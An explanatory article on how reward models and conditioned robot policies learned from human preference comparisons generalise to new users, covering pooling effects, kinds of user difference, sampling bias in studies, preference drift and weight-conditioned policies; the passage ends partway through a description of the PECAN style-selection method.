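# Generalising learned robot policies to new users with different preferences

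## Policies, rewards and what counts as a new user

A robot policy is the rule by which a robot chooses an action from what it observes. Engineers can write this rule by hand or train it on data from people, such as demonstrations, corrections and judgements about which of two attempts went better. The people who supply that data are the policy's training users. Outside the laboratory, the robot works for other people, some of whom want the same task done differently. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes for households that differ on where the plates should go. Generalising a policy to new users means making the robot act well for a person who contributed nothing to its training, with little or no data about that person.

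Much of the theory comes from work on language models, where the same equations apply with a chatbot's reply in place of a robot's motion. Most of the robot experiments run in simulation, and the "users" are often short programs that answer questions according to a fixed rule.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one attempt at carrying a mug from the counter to the table. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step of a trajectory, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error until its trajectories have a high total reward. An engineer can write the reward function by hand for some tasks, but this rarely works for "carry the mug the way this person likes", partly because people often cannot say exactly what they like.

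Reinforcement learning from human preferences avoids this problem in two steps. The first step trains a reward model, which scores trajectories by how well they suit a person, on answers to preference queries. Each query asks a person which of two trajectories they prefer. The second step trains a policy to maximise the learned reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks. Human raters compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. They compared clips rather than scoring them because people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 answers performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900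 answers, given in under an hour. Work from 2026 on personalised robots still uses the same two steps.

To turn answers into rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. For a user u with reward r_u, and two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂,

P(u prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(r_u(τ₁) − r_u(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who wins in much the same way. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

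The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every trajectory's reward doesn't change the predicted answers. The scale of the rewards can vary between users, because a user who answers very consistently can end up with much larger fitted rewards than one who wavers. Poddar and colleagues point out that uneven scales make it harder to train one policy for many users, and they bound the rewards to prevent this.

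### One reward per user

The formula has a subscript u, so it allows each person their own reward. Learning a whole reward model from scratch for everybody would take far too many questions. A common shortcut splits the reward into a shared part and a personal part:

r_u(τ) = w_u · φ(τ).

Here φ(τ) is a list of features of the trajectory, the same for everyone, and w_u is a list of weights that records how much user u likes or dislikes each feature. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. An encoder, usually a neural network, computes the features from raw states or images, and they form the robot's representation of the trajectory. A new user needs only a new w_u, which may be a handful of numbers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) developed this form for language models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Kalra,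 Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use a version of it for simulated robots and driving in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Other methods feed the network a learned user code instead of multiplying by weights.

For example, a robot might carry a mug along either of two paths, each described by its height above the table and its distance from a laptop, on scales from 0 to 1. The high path has features (0.9, 0.2), so it keeps the mug high above the table but passes close to the laptop. The wide path has features (0.2, 0.9). User A cares only about height, with weights (1, 0), and user B cares only about the laptop, with weights (0, 1). User C, who arrives after training, wants the mug low and away from the laptop, with weights (−1, 1).

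| | Weights | Reward of high path | Reward of wide path | Probability of preferring the wide path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| User B | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| User C | (−1, 1) | −0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The averaged reward scores both paths at 0.55, so it gives a policy no basis for choosing between them, although A and B each clearly prefer one. For C, the averaged model predicts a 0.50 probability of choosing the wide path, but the true probability is 0.80.

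The features already describe what C wants, so a few answers from C could be enough to find the right weights. A user who cared about keeping the mug level would be harder to serve, because neither feature measures tilt and no choice of weights can account for it.

### What one reward model learns from mixed users

The standard practice is to drop the subscript u, pool everyone's answers and fit one reward, which treats disagreement as noise. Christiano and colleagues pooled answers from several contractors in their Atari experiments, where human feedback sometimes did worse than simulated feedback. They listed inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason.

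In the mug example, the preferences of A and B users cancel out when the two groups are the same size. With six A users for every four B users, the fitted reward is higher for the high path, and every B user always gets the motion they like less. Barreto and colleagues make the same point with a split of 51% to 49%. A system that must choose before identifying the user can either leave 49% of people unhappy all the time or randomise and leave everybody unhappy about half the time. If it can identify the user first, its expected result is never worse, and it is better whenever users disagree about which option to take.

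The pooled reward ranks trajectories by Borda count, a voting rule, and is not in general an average of people's rewards. The Borda count of a trajectory is the chance that a randomly drawn user prefers it to another trajectory, averaged over the other trajectories in the pool. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model produces this ranking when it is fitted to data with hidden context, meaning something that affects the answers but that the reward model never receives as input. Here, the hidden context is the identity of the person answering.

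This can give odd results. Suppose the pool holds a high path, a middle path and a low path. Six users in ten rank them high, middle, low, and the other four rank them middle, low, high. The high path beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 0.60. The middle path beats the high one 40% of the time and the low one always, so its average is 0.70. The fitted reward therefore ranks the middle path first, even though most users prefer the high path. Without the low path in the pool, the high path would rank first. Many people would call the middle path a decent compromise, but it ranks first because of which trajectories happened to be in the queries, not because anyone decided to favour it.

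Borda count also depends only on the order in which each person ranks the options, so strong feelings carry no extra weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the poorer minority badly needs the information. Showing it gives the higher average benefit across all users, yet the pooled reward favours leaving it out. They also prove that when context is hidden, no algorithm can always recover the ordering by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers. The Borda and average-benefit orderings do agree when disagreement behaves like random noise with the same distribution for every option, but that is a poor description of users with opposed aims.

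The Borda proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit anything. Robot datasets don't meet these assumptions. For example, Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. The result is therefore best read as showing only the direction in which pooling shifts the learned reward.

In one of Kalra and colleagues' robot experiments, set in a simulated kitchen, one simulated user wanted the microwave opened and another wanted the kettle moved. A single reward model predicted their held-out answers with an average accuracy of 50.0%. The policy trained on that reward opened the microwave in 55% of attempts and never moved the kettle. In a reaching task, four users each wanted the arm to go to a different goal, and the single model's accuracy ranged from 24% for one user to 85% for another. At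 24%, the model did much worse than guessing and got most of that user's answers backwards.

### Who counts as a new user

Those failures involved people whose preferences were in the training data. Researchers use at least three different tests of whether a personalised model works for somebody new.

In the easiest test, the model must predict how a user from the training data would judge new trajectories. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation, and they observe that Poddar and colleagues had tested their own method only in this way, although in principle it could work for new users.

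A harder test uses an unseen user, who contributed nothing to training but comes from the same distribution as the training users. Barreto and colleagues ran this test with synthetic users who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, which allows 8,192 different users. They sampled one group for training and a second group of 500 for testing.

Their theory explains why this is harder. With m training users who each answer n queries, the gap between the error measured in training and the error over the whole population has a bound that depends mainly on

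(1/m) × [ (1/n) × variation within users + variation between users ],

where "variation" means the variance of the model's prediction error. (The bound grows roughly with the square root of this quantity.) Asking each person more questions shrinks the first term in the brackets and leaves the second alone. Only more people reduce that one. For a fixed budget of answers, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a freshly drawn person. Robot datasets tend to sit at the other extreme. In the hardest kitchen task of Kalra and colleagues, the data for one of the methods held 9,600 labels, and all of them came from four simulated users.

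An out-of-distribution user is an unseen user whose preferences or behaviour lie outside the range of the training users. User C is an example because neither A nor B wants the mug low. Kalra and colleagues test this case by training on users who want three of the four goals in the reaching task, then introducing a user who wants the fourth.

Labels in papers do not always match these definitions. Kalra and colleagues also report "in-distribution" results for new users. Each of their simulated users is defined only by a preferred objective, so a new user who wants the kettle moved is identical to the training user who wants the same. Testing on these new users is in effect the same as asking the training users new queries. The distinction between new users and new queries would matter with real people, because two people who both want the kettle moved can still disagree about speed or how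 close the arm comes to their face.

The amount of data the new user supplies also matters. Zero-shot adaptation uses no data from the new user, and few-shot adaptation uses a small amount, though what counts as small varies. Kalra and colleagues use 15 answers per user in the simplest kitchen and 250 for a simulated humanoid. At three to five seconds an answer, 250 questions would take a person 12 to 21 minutes, or longer if the clips ran for more than a second or two.

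### Preference accuracy and what the robot then does

Most of this work reports preference accuracy, the share of a user's held-out preference queries that a reward model answers correctly. The right baseline is often higher than the 50% expected from guessing, because people share many preferences and a model with no information about the individual can still score well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots, attributes the above-chance scores of such models to a partial overlap between personal and general preferences. The best model it tested stayed below 76% in every domain. On the simulated humanoid of Kalra and colleagues, the single pooled reward model reached 76% across five users who each had a different objective, so a personalised method that scored 78% would have improved on it by two percentage points.

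Even a very accurate reward model can produce a bad policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this on three simulated robot tasks. The reward models learned from more than 52,000 comparisons, all answered by one fixed reward function, so differences between users could not have caused the bad policies.

| Task | Preference accuracy on test queries | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
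|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon came towards the mouth from the front in nearly all the example trajectories. On those examples, the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which turns negative once the spoon passes the mouth, predicted the answers about as well as the plain distance. The learned reward relied on the signed distance. When the policy maximised that reward, it pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The learned reward scored this behaviour above proper feeding, so the fault lay in the reward, not in the policy's training.

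A reward model's accuracy is measured on a particular set of trajectory pairs, but during training the model scores whatever the current policy produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues formally that if these trajectories differ a lot from the test pairs, the accuracy figure may be misleading. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017. When they collected all the human feedback at the start of training, some policies learned bizarre behaviour, such as endless rallies in the video game Pong. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

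How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy seems to depend on how the reward model is used. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two in a synthetic language-model setting. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict results when the reward model picks the best of several finished replies. For full reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. A robot that generates ten candidate motions and runs the highest-scoring one is closer to the picking case, so accuracy might be somewhat more reliable there.

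With several users, a method can still predict answers well and produce policies that often fail. In the two-user kitchen, the version of Kalra and colleagues' method that trains on anonymous answers predicted 90.4% of each user's held-out answers. Its policies succeeded 52% of the time for the user who wanted the microwave opened and 15% for the one who wanted the kettle moved. The method that predicts answers better can even produce the worse policy. On a simulated highway, one user cared only about avoiding collisions. The anonymous version predicted this user's answers better than the single pooled model did, 73% against 65%, although with 15 test queries per user that is a difference of about one answer. Its policy did much worse, averaging −20.5 against −6.3, where each collision loses a point. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few varied examples of careful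 driving.

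## Why new users want different things from the training users

In the formula r_u(τ) = w_u · φ(τ), a new user can differ from the training users in four ways. They may put different weights (w_u) on the same features (φ), care about something the features leave out, have a body that moves differently, or have different habits when answering queries. Any of these can make a robot do the wrong thing, but they need different remedies.

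### Four differences and the reward formula

Different weights are the simplest case. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses simulated passengers to test a controller for self-driving cars. One of them, Alice, cares only about speed. Another, Bob, scores each moment of the ride as

speed − 2 × |forward acceleration| − 3 × |sideways acceleration| − 4 × motion sickness.

With these four quantities as the features, Alice's weights are (1, 0, 0, 0) and Bob's are (1, −2, −3, −4). If a robot already computes all four features, it needs only new weights for Bob, as with user C and the mug.

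Suppose instead that every training user is like Alice. Speed alone predicts their answers, so the encoder can fit them without representing acceleration. Bob's true reward is then w_u · φ(τ) + v_u · ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) holds the features that the encoder leaves out and v_u holds his weights on them. Asking Bob more questions and adjusting w_u can help only where a missing feature is correlated with one that the encoder kept. For example, a penalty on speed would make the car corner more gently, but it would also make the car drive very slowly on straight roads.

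Physical differences matter because a trajectory includes what happens to the person's body. Suppose the car can take a bend at 20 metres per second with a sideways acceleration of 3, or at 15 with a sideways acceleration of 1.7. If Bob never gets motion sick, he scores the two options 11.0 and 9.9 and prefers the faster one. If the faster option gives him a sickness score of 1 and the slower one 0.5, the totals become 7.0 and 7.9 and he prefers the slower one. His weights are the same in both cases, but the same driving produces different values of φ(τ).

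The same thing happens with real robots. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a robot arm that feeds people with limited movement. Two participants had little or no neck movement, so the arm had to place the food inside their mouths. They may value an easy bite just as much as anyone else does, but a policy trained only on people who can lean forward might never produce a motion that ends inside the mouth, and its reward model would not have been trained on any.

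Answering habits affect the data without affecting what the person wants. One way to include them is to extend the Bradley-Terry model:

P(u prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(β_u × [r_u(τ₁) − r_u(τ₂)] + b_u).

Here β_u measures how consistently the person answers, and b_u is their tendency to pick whichever trajectory they see first. Two people might both prefer the wide path for the mug by a reward difference of 1. The first, with β_u = 1 and no order bias, chooses the wide path 73% of the time. The second, with β_u = 0.3 and b_u = 0.5, chooses the worse path 55% of the time when it is shown first. Fitting a reward model without β_u and b_u would explain these different choices by giving the two people different weights. Showing the pair in random order stops b_u from favouring one kind of motion, but differences in β_u remain.

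Response times may help separate strong preferences from weak ones. In *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, a thesis on tasks such as robot-assisted dressing, Li (2025) combined people's choices with how long they took to choose. In simulations, this reduced errors in identifying the most preferred option by up to 55%. This method could be less reliable for a new user with a tremor, who may be slow to press a button even when their preference is strong.

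### Differences between groups

Culture affects how close people like others to be. Sorokowska and colleagues (2017) asked nearly 9,000 people in 42 countries to mark on a graphic how near another person could come during a conversation. In The Psychologist magazine's summary, the average preferred distance from a stranger ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania. Age and gender also influenced the answers.

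The more people within a country vary, the less their nationality helps predict one person's answer. If individual preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm in both countries, a random Romanian wants more room than a random Argentine about 92% of the time. If the standard deviation is 60 cm, this falls to 76%. Nationality would predict even less for other pairs of countries, because they are closer together.

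These distances are between people, and people may prefer different distances from robots. Joosse and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in How an Engagement-Seeking Robot Should Approach a Group of People*, surveyed 181 people online in China, the US and Argentina. Participants generally wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate space, but Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than American participants did. The literature reviewed in *SensHRPS* (2025) suggests that preferred distance also varies substantially with the robot's size, direction of movement and social role, and that studies measure it in very different ways. A country's average preferred distance from one robot is therefore a weak guide to the distance people there would prefer from another.

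There is less evidence that preferences differ by age. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that older adults want robots to help with chores, managing information and handling objects, but not with every household task. These findings alone don't establish an age difference, because younger people may have similar preferences.

People with less movement may want a robot to do more on its own, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results neither confirm nor rule this out. In a laboratory, a robot arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. In the low-autonomy mode, the user decided how the fork speared the fruit, how it approached the mouth and when. Three other modes each automated one of these decisions. Participants' ratings of the modes did not differ significantly, and neither did those of eight more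 people with impairments who watched videos of an actor using the robot.

The six laboratory participants with more severe limitations gave higher scores on the questions about autonomy than the other four (p < 0.03). Their scores were higher across the modes in general, and the researchers found no significant interaction between impairment and mode, so the result does not show that they preferred more autonomy. In the reward formula, a bonus that applies to every option is a constant, which cancels when a person compares two options. Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that people with milder limitations expected more from the robot. With ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in which mode each group prefers.

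Participants asked for different things. One person with a high spinal cord injury wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed. Another, with a condition that stiffens the joints, liked the robot to act on its own for most things but wanted it to ask him what to do after a failure. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes another small sample, in which disabled users of an assistive arm chose manual control over the automatic mode even though manual control took more effort.

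Autonomy may also be too crude a feature. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people to rate how much control they would feel they had over four household robots, based on descriptions. On a five-point scale, their fitted model gives these drops relative to a robot that the user steers directly:

| Robot | Drop in sense of control |
|---|---|
| Acts alone, following the user's program | 0.87 |
| Steered remotely by a hired operator | 2.00 |
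| Acts alone, following the manufacturer's program | 1.88 |

Most of the loss came from a third party's involvement. A reward model whose only relevant feature was how autonomous the robot is could not represent this, however accurately it fitted each user's weight on that feature.

The clearest group difference is between novices and people who know a device. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, studied 24 nondisabled people walking in ankle exoskeletons (powered braces that assist each step). Participants adjusted the strength and timing of the assistance by feel, without knowing which settings they were changing. The 12 who knew the technology chose more torque (turning force) than the 12 novices. The novices also chose more torque as the experiment went on, so their preferences may start to move towards those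 of experienced users during the first session. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking with worn loads* (2021) likewise notes that experienced users can walk comfortably with larger torques.

### Variation within a group

Individual participants in Ingraham and colleagues' study also differed widely. Their preferred torques ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, a span of 11.5, while the standard deviation of one person's repeated choices averaged 1.7. If all 24 people had wanted the same torque, single choices would typically have spanned about 6.6 newton-metres from random variation alone, so much of the spread probably reflects real differences between people. The evidence is weaker for timing. Preferred timings spanned 5.1% of the walking cycle, with a standard deviation of 1.5% across one person's repeats, and random variation alone could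 produce a span that large in single choices.

Participants' height and weight had no effect on which exoskeleton settings they preferred, although engineers commonly use both to tune the devices, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

A newer study found wide variation in an even narrower group. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues asked 11 healthy people with no exoskeleton experience to tune four timings on a hip exoskeleton. Their choices for the same timing differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. One timing varied much less than the others, so a designer might be able to fix it for everyone and personalise only the rest. Shifting a timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy people used. They may have chosen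 for comfort instead, or they may have been fairly indifferent between nearby settings, in which case the spread overstates how much their preferences differ.

When a task offers many choices, as table setting does, knowing which broad group a person belongs to can say little about what they will choose. *DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) collected 995 virtual table settings from 199 paid online participants in the US. Participants chose from 125 objects, 25 each of plates, cups, forks, knives and spoons. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model that processes images and text, to predict which objects a person would choose.

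| Examples of the person's earlier settings | Exact object predicted | Layout error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 0.174 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.116 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.108 |

Someone who knew that the next object was a fork and picked one of the 25 at random would be right 4% of the time, which is about how well the model did with no examples. Two examples more than doubled its accuracy, although it still chose the wrong object about nine times in ten. Some of these errors may be due to the limits of the 2024 model, and some to people not choosing the same fork every time. Exact matching is also a strict test, since a person may be happy with several different forks. Newman and colleagues report that earlier methods, trained on large collections of preferences for one task, also often generalised poorly to held-out people because individual differences were large.

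A person's own behaviour can also be a misleading guide to their preferences. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether a self-driving car should copy the way its owner drives, using 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a course themselves. In a later session, they rode as passengers and rated four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. They were not told which was theirs.

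Nine of the 15 students preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one task, and on average the preferred style was more defensive (p = 0.012). On each task, at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style. Perceived style had a correlation of 0.86 with preferred style and 0.40 with actual style. A reward model trained on these students' driving would thus learn weights that suit them as drivers and apply those weights when they are passengers. The simulator gave no sensation of motion, and some students may have wanted a style in between the four on offer.

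### Who supplies the training data

Many preference studies recruit whoever is easy to reach. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car assistant should speak up, recruited its 41 participants through university mailing lists and a recruitment panel. The table compares this sample with the others.

| Study | What people used or judged | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Simulated self-driving car | 15 students, 12 of them aged 18–24 |
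| Ingraham and colleagues | Ankle exoskeleton | 24 nondisabled people |
| Newman and colleagues | Virtual table settings | 199 paid US participants, ages not collected |
| Yang and colleagues | Descriptions of household robots | 21 people at a US university, aged 18–34 |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | 11 healthy people |
| *When2Talk* | In-car assistant | 41 people aged 19–30 |

Many of the people who would benefit most from household robots and exoskeletons are old or disabled, but researchers sometimes ask nondisabled people to judge on their behalf. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021), nondisabled users tried a robot that feeds people, fits shoes and helps them into a jacket, and the researchers asked whether they saw benefits for dependent users. Attitudes to technology can also skew a sample. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience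 in Human-Machine Interaction*, write that earlier studies of autonomous vehicles often had too many technology enthusiasts and focused on drivers instead of passengers. In their own field studies, 144 people rode in autonomous vehicles in real traffic.

Able-bodied testers are not always good substitutes for users with motor impairments, even for something as basic as timing. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) compared how long a robot took to feed yogurt to three able-bodied people and eight people with motor impairments. The times differed significantly (p = 0.0004), despite the small groups.

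Recruitment can create all four differences at once. A student pool may contain only a narrow range of weights, nobody who needs food placed inside the mouth, and mostly people who answer on-screen questions quickly. Collecting more answers from the same kind of people doesn't fix this, because Barreto and colleagues' bound covers only new users drawn from the same population. If 2% of the pool is over 75, an engineer can give their answers more weight, but the results then rely heavily on a few people. Reweighting can't help if the pool includes nobody over 75.

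Simulated users hide the problem differently, because the researcher chooses the features first and then creates users who give them different weights. A new user cannot care about a missing feature unless the researcher adds one. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* describes its passengers as test cases, not as models of a population. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) group users by their labels. They warn that a small group of annotators can determine what a system learns and that robots will meet vulnerable people, but their own tests are also simulated, on locomotion tasks.

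Better recruitment takes more work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to mount the robot arm on a tripod because moving participants out of their wheelchairs was too difficult. Each participant also needed different adjustments to the controls. Participants had to be able to use both the voice and web interfaces, so even this study left out some of the people a feeding robot might serve.

### Changes within one person

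The same user can want different things on different occasions. Participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study rated voice control above the web interface on most questions when they ate alone, but rated the web interface higher on most questions when they ate with a caregiver and talked during the meal. One participant complained that voice commands interrupted the conversation, although another liked being able to say what he wanted and carry on talking.

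What users want also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues' participants wanted more control when a mistake could do more harm, such as when a robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people, 115 of them in Germany, about an in-car assistant. On average, respondents wanted an autonomy level of 2.77 for giving a weather update, 1.48 for overtaking the vehicle ahead and 0.53 for starting a movie. In Basu and colleagues' simulator, the gap between students' own driving styles and the styles they preferred also changed significantly with the driving task.

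A user's preferences can depend on the context c, which can be written as r_u(τ, c) = w_u(c) · φ(τ). This differs from a change of population because the training users can experience several contexts. If the robot records the context with each answer, the data show how a person's preferences change between, for example, eating alone and eating in company, and a new user's may change in a similar way. The data contain no such comparison for kinds of people who never took part. If the robot doesn't record the context, it faces Siththaranjan and colleagues' hidden-context problem even with a single user. Someone who firmly prefers voice when alone and a screen in company would look indifferent between the two.

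Familiarity usually changes preferences in one direction, at least at first. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites earlier work in which people let a robot come closer over the first one or two sessions, then kept it at roughly the same distance. A robot that asks about distance only on the first day may soon be staying farther away than its users want. Similarly, the exoskeleton novices came to prefer more torque over time. This change may explain part of the difference between novices and knowledgeable users, but people who choose to work with exoskeletons might have liked stronger assistance from the start. Following the same novices for several months would help separate the two explanations.

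Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026), in *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, distinguish long-term from short-term preferences, and individual preferences from those shared by a group or by everyone. They suggest starting from shared preferences when the robot has no history with a user, then relying on the person's own interactions as these accumulate. With a returning user, the robot must also decide how far to rely on earlier answers. As a rough guide from Ingraham and colleagues' repeat trials with ankle exoskeletons, a change of 1 or 2 newton-metres between trials could easily be ordinary variation, but a steady rise of 5 over a week would be a good reason to fit w_u again.

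## Conditioning a policy on a description of the user

Refitting w_u updates the robot's estimate of what a person wants, but the robot still needs a policy that acts on the new estimate. Training a separate policy could take millions of simulated steps for each user. Conditioning a single policy on the user avoids this retraining. An ordinary policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s, while a conditioned policy π(a | s, z) also depends on a user code z, a vector describing the user. With the same network, the robot can carry a mug high for one value of z and keep it away from the laptop for another, so serving a new person only requires finding their z.

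When such a policy learns from rewards, the training program draws a code z, scores the robot's behaviour with a reward that depends on z, and adjusts the network to increase that reward. Over many rounds, similar states appear with different codes and rewards, so the network's actions come to depend on z. Engineers then freeze the network and change only z from one user to the next.

The code that describes the user can be a list of weights on objectives named by an engineer, a style the user picks on a screen, or a vector that a second network computes from the user's answers to preference queries. A robot can also infer this code from how its partner moves, without asking any questions.

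### Weights on known objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning adds up several reward functions, such as one for speed and one for saving energy, using weights w. The user code z is then w. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) trained one network over all such weightings and reused each piece of experience. If the program logs each objective's reward separately, it can rescore the same episode under different weights. An episode in which the robot dashes across a room and hits a chair scores well for someone who cares only about speed and badly for someone who wants quiet.

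*PD-MORL* (2022) used a single network for continuous robot control and drew a new weight vector uniformly at random for each training episode. It also fitted an interpolator that maps a user's stated weights onto a normalised scale. Without a step like this, equal weights don't mean equal importance when one reward runs into the thousands and another stays below 1.

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated household robot that searches for an object using only camera images. The policy takes weights on five objectives: time efficiency, path efficiency, house exploration, object exploration and safety (avoiding collisions and places where the robot could get stuck). The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training took 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses, and the test used 100 episodes in 67 other houses. In the table, the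 favoured objective has a weight of 0.5 and the other four have 0.125 each.

| Favoured objective | Object found | Average steps | House exploration reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 60% | 86 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Time efficiency | 56% | 52 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| House exploration | 68% | 159 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Safety | 50% | 52 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The weights clearly change what the robot does. With exploration favoured, it searches about three times as long as it does with time efficiency favoured. The time and safety settings, however, produce similar behaviour. Both end the search after about 52 steps with little exploration, probably because a robot that stops early has fewer chances to hit something. Hwang and colleagues treat finding the object as something every user expects, so there is no weight for it, and a user who asks for safety gets a robot that finds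 the object half the time. (With 100 episodes per setting, the difference between 50% and 60% could be chance.)

The researchers also trained a separate policy for each favoured objective. The one for house exploration earned 2.87 in exploration reward, nearly three times as much as the conditioned policy, but it took 351 steps on average and found the object in only 20% of episodes. Training one network across many weightings took less computation here and also produced a more useful robot.

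Explicit weights can describe only users the engineer anticipated. User C from the mug example, with weights (−1, 1), can't be described this way because the scheme doesn't allow negative weights. The engineer would have to add "keep the mug low" as a separate objective.

Even users who have a code may be rare in training. When a program draws five weights uniformly, the chance that any one exceeds 0.9 is 5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0005, or about one episode in 2,000. Someone who cares about almost nothing except quiet is an ordinary customer for a household robot, but the policy gets very little training on such users. Drawing extreme weights more often would help them but leave less training for everyone else.

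### Finding a new user's weights

With the policy frozen, a new user's whole description is five numbers, and Hwang and colleagues tested three ways of estimating them. In the first, the person steers the robot through one episode. The program then searches for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions, by minimising

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, w).

In the second method, the person answers preference queries, and the program fits the weights w with the Bradley-Terry model. In a variant, the person compares two groups of trajectories. All the trajectories in a group come from the same weights, so random variation between episodes partly averages out. Each answer rules out a region of possible weights. In the third method, the person describes what they want, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT turns the description into weights.

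Real people supplied the demonstrations and answers, but they followed the preferences in five written scenarios rather than their own. In one of the paper's examples, the robot must search a house at midnight without waking a child. Experts wrote down the right weights for each scenario, and the researchers compared the estimated weights with them using cosine similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then showed people a scenario with two trajectories, one generated for that scenario and one for another, and asked which suited it better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

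| What the person supplied | Similarity to experts' weights | Intended trajectory preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.36 | 55% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 59% |
| 1 written instruction | 0.61 | 60% |

The similarities are less impressive than they look, because a robot that ignored the user and weighted all five objectives equally would score at least 0.45, and it would score 0.63 if the experts had split the weight evenly between two objectives. With 50 ordinary comparisons, the fit scored lower than that. The fitted weights were also extremely concentrated, which suggests that the fit put nearly all the weight on one objective, often the wrong one. It took 500 ordinary comparisons to reach 0.90.

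Comparing groups of trajectories requires fewer answers than comparing single trajectories, but the person has to watch just as many. Fifty comparisons between single trajectories, 25 between groups of two and 10 between groups of five all require watching 100 trajectories. For the same viewing time, groups of two gave by far the best estimate.

Even then, people preferred the intended trajectory only 65% of the time. The weights were nearly right, so much of the remaining error probably comes from the policy, which behaves very similarly for hurried and cautious users. Some may also come from judging a scenario by a single episode.

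### Letting the user pick a style

A user may find it easier to try a few behaviours and adjust than to answer dozens of questions. *PECAN*, by Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, therefore lets the user move a slider or click on a square to choose a style, such as how far a robot arm stays from the person. The chosen position is the user code, and the robot then performs every task it knows in that style.

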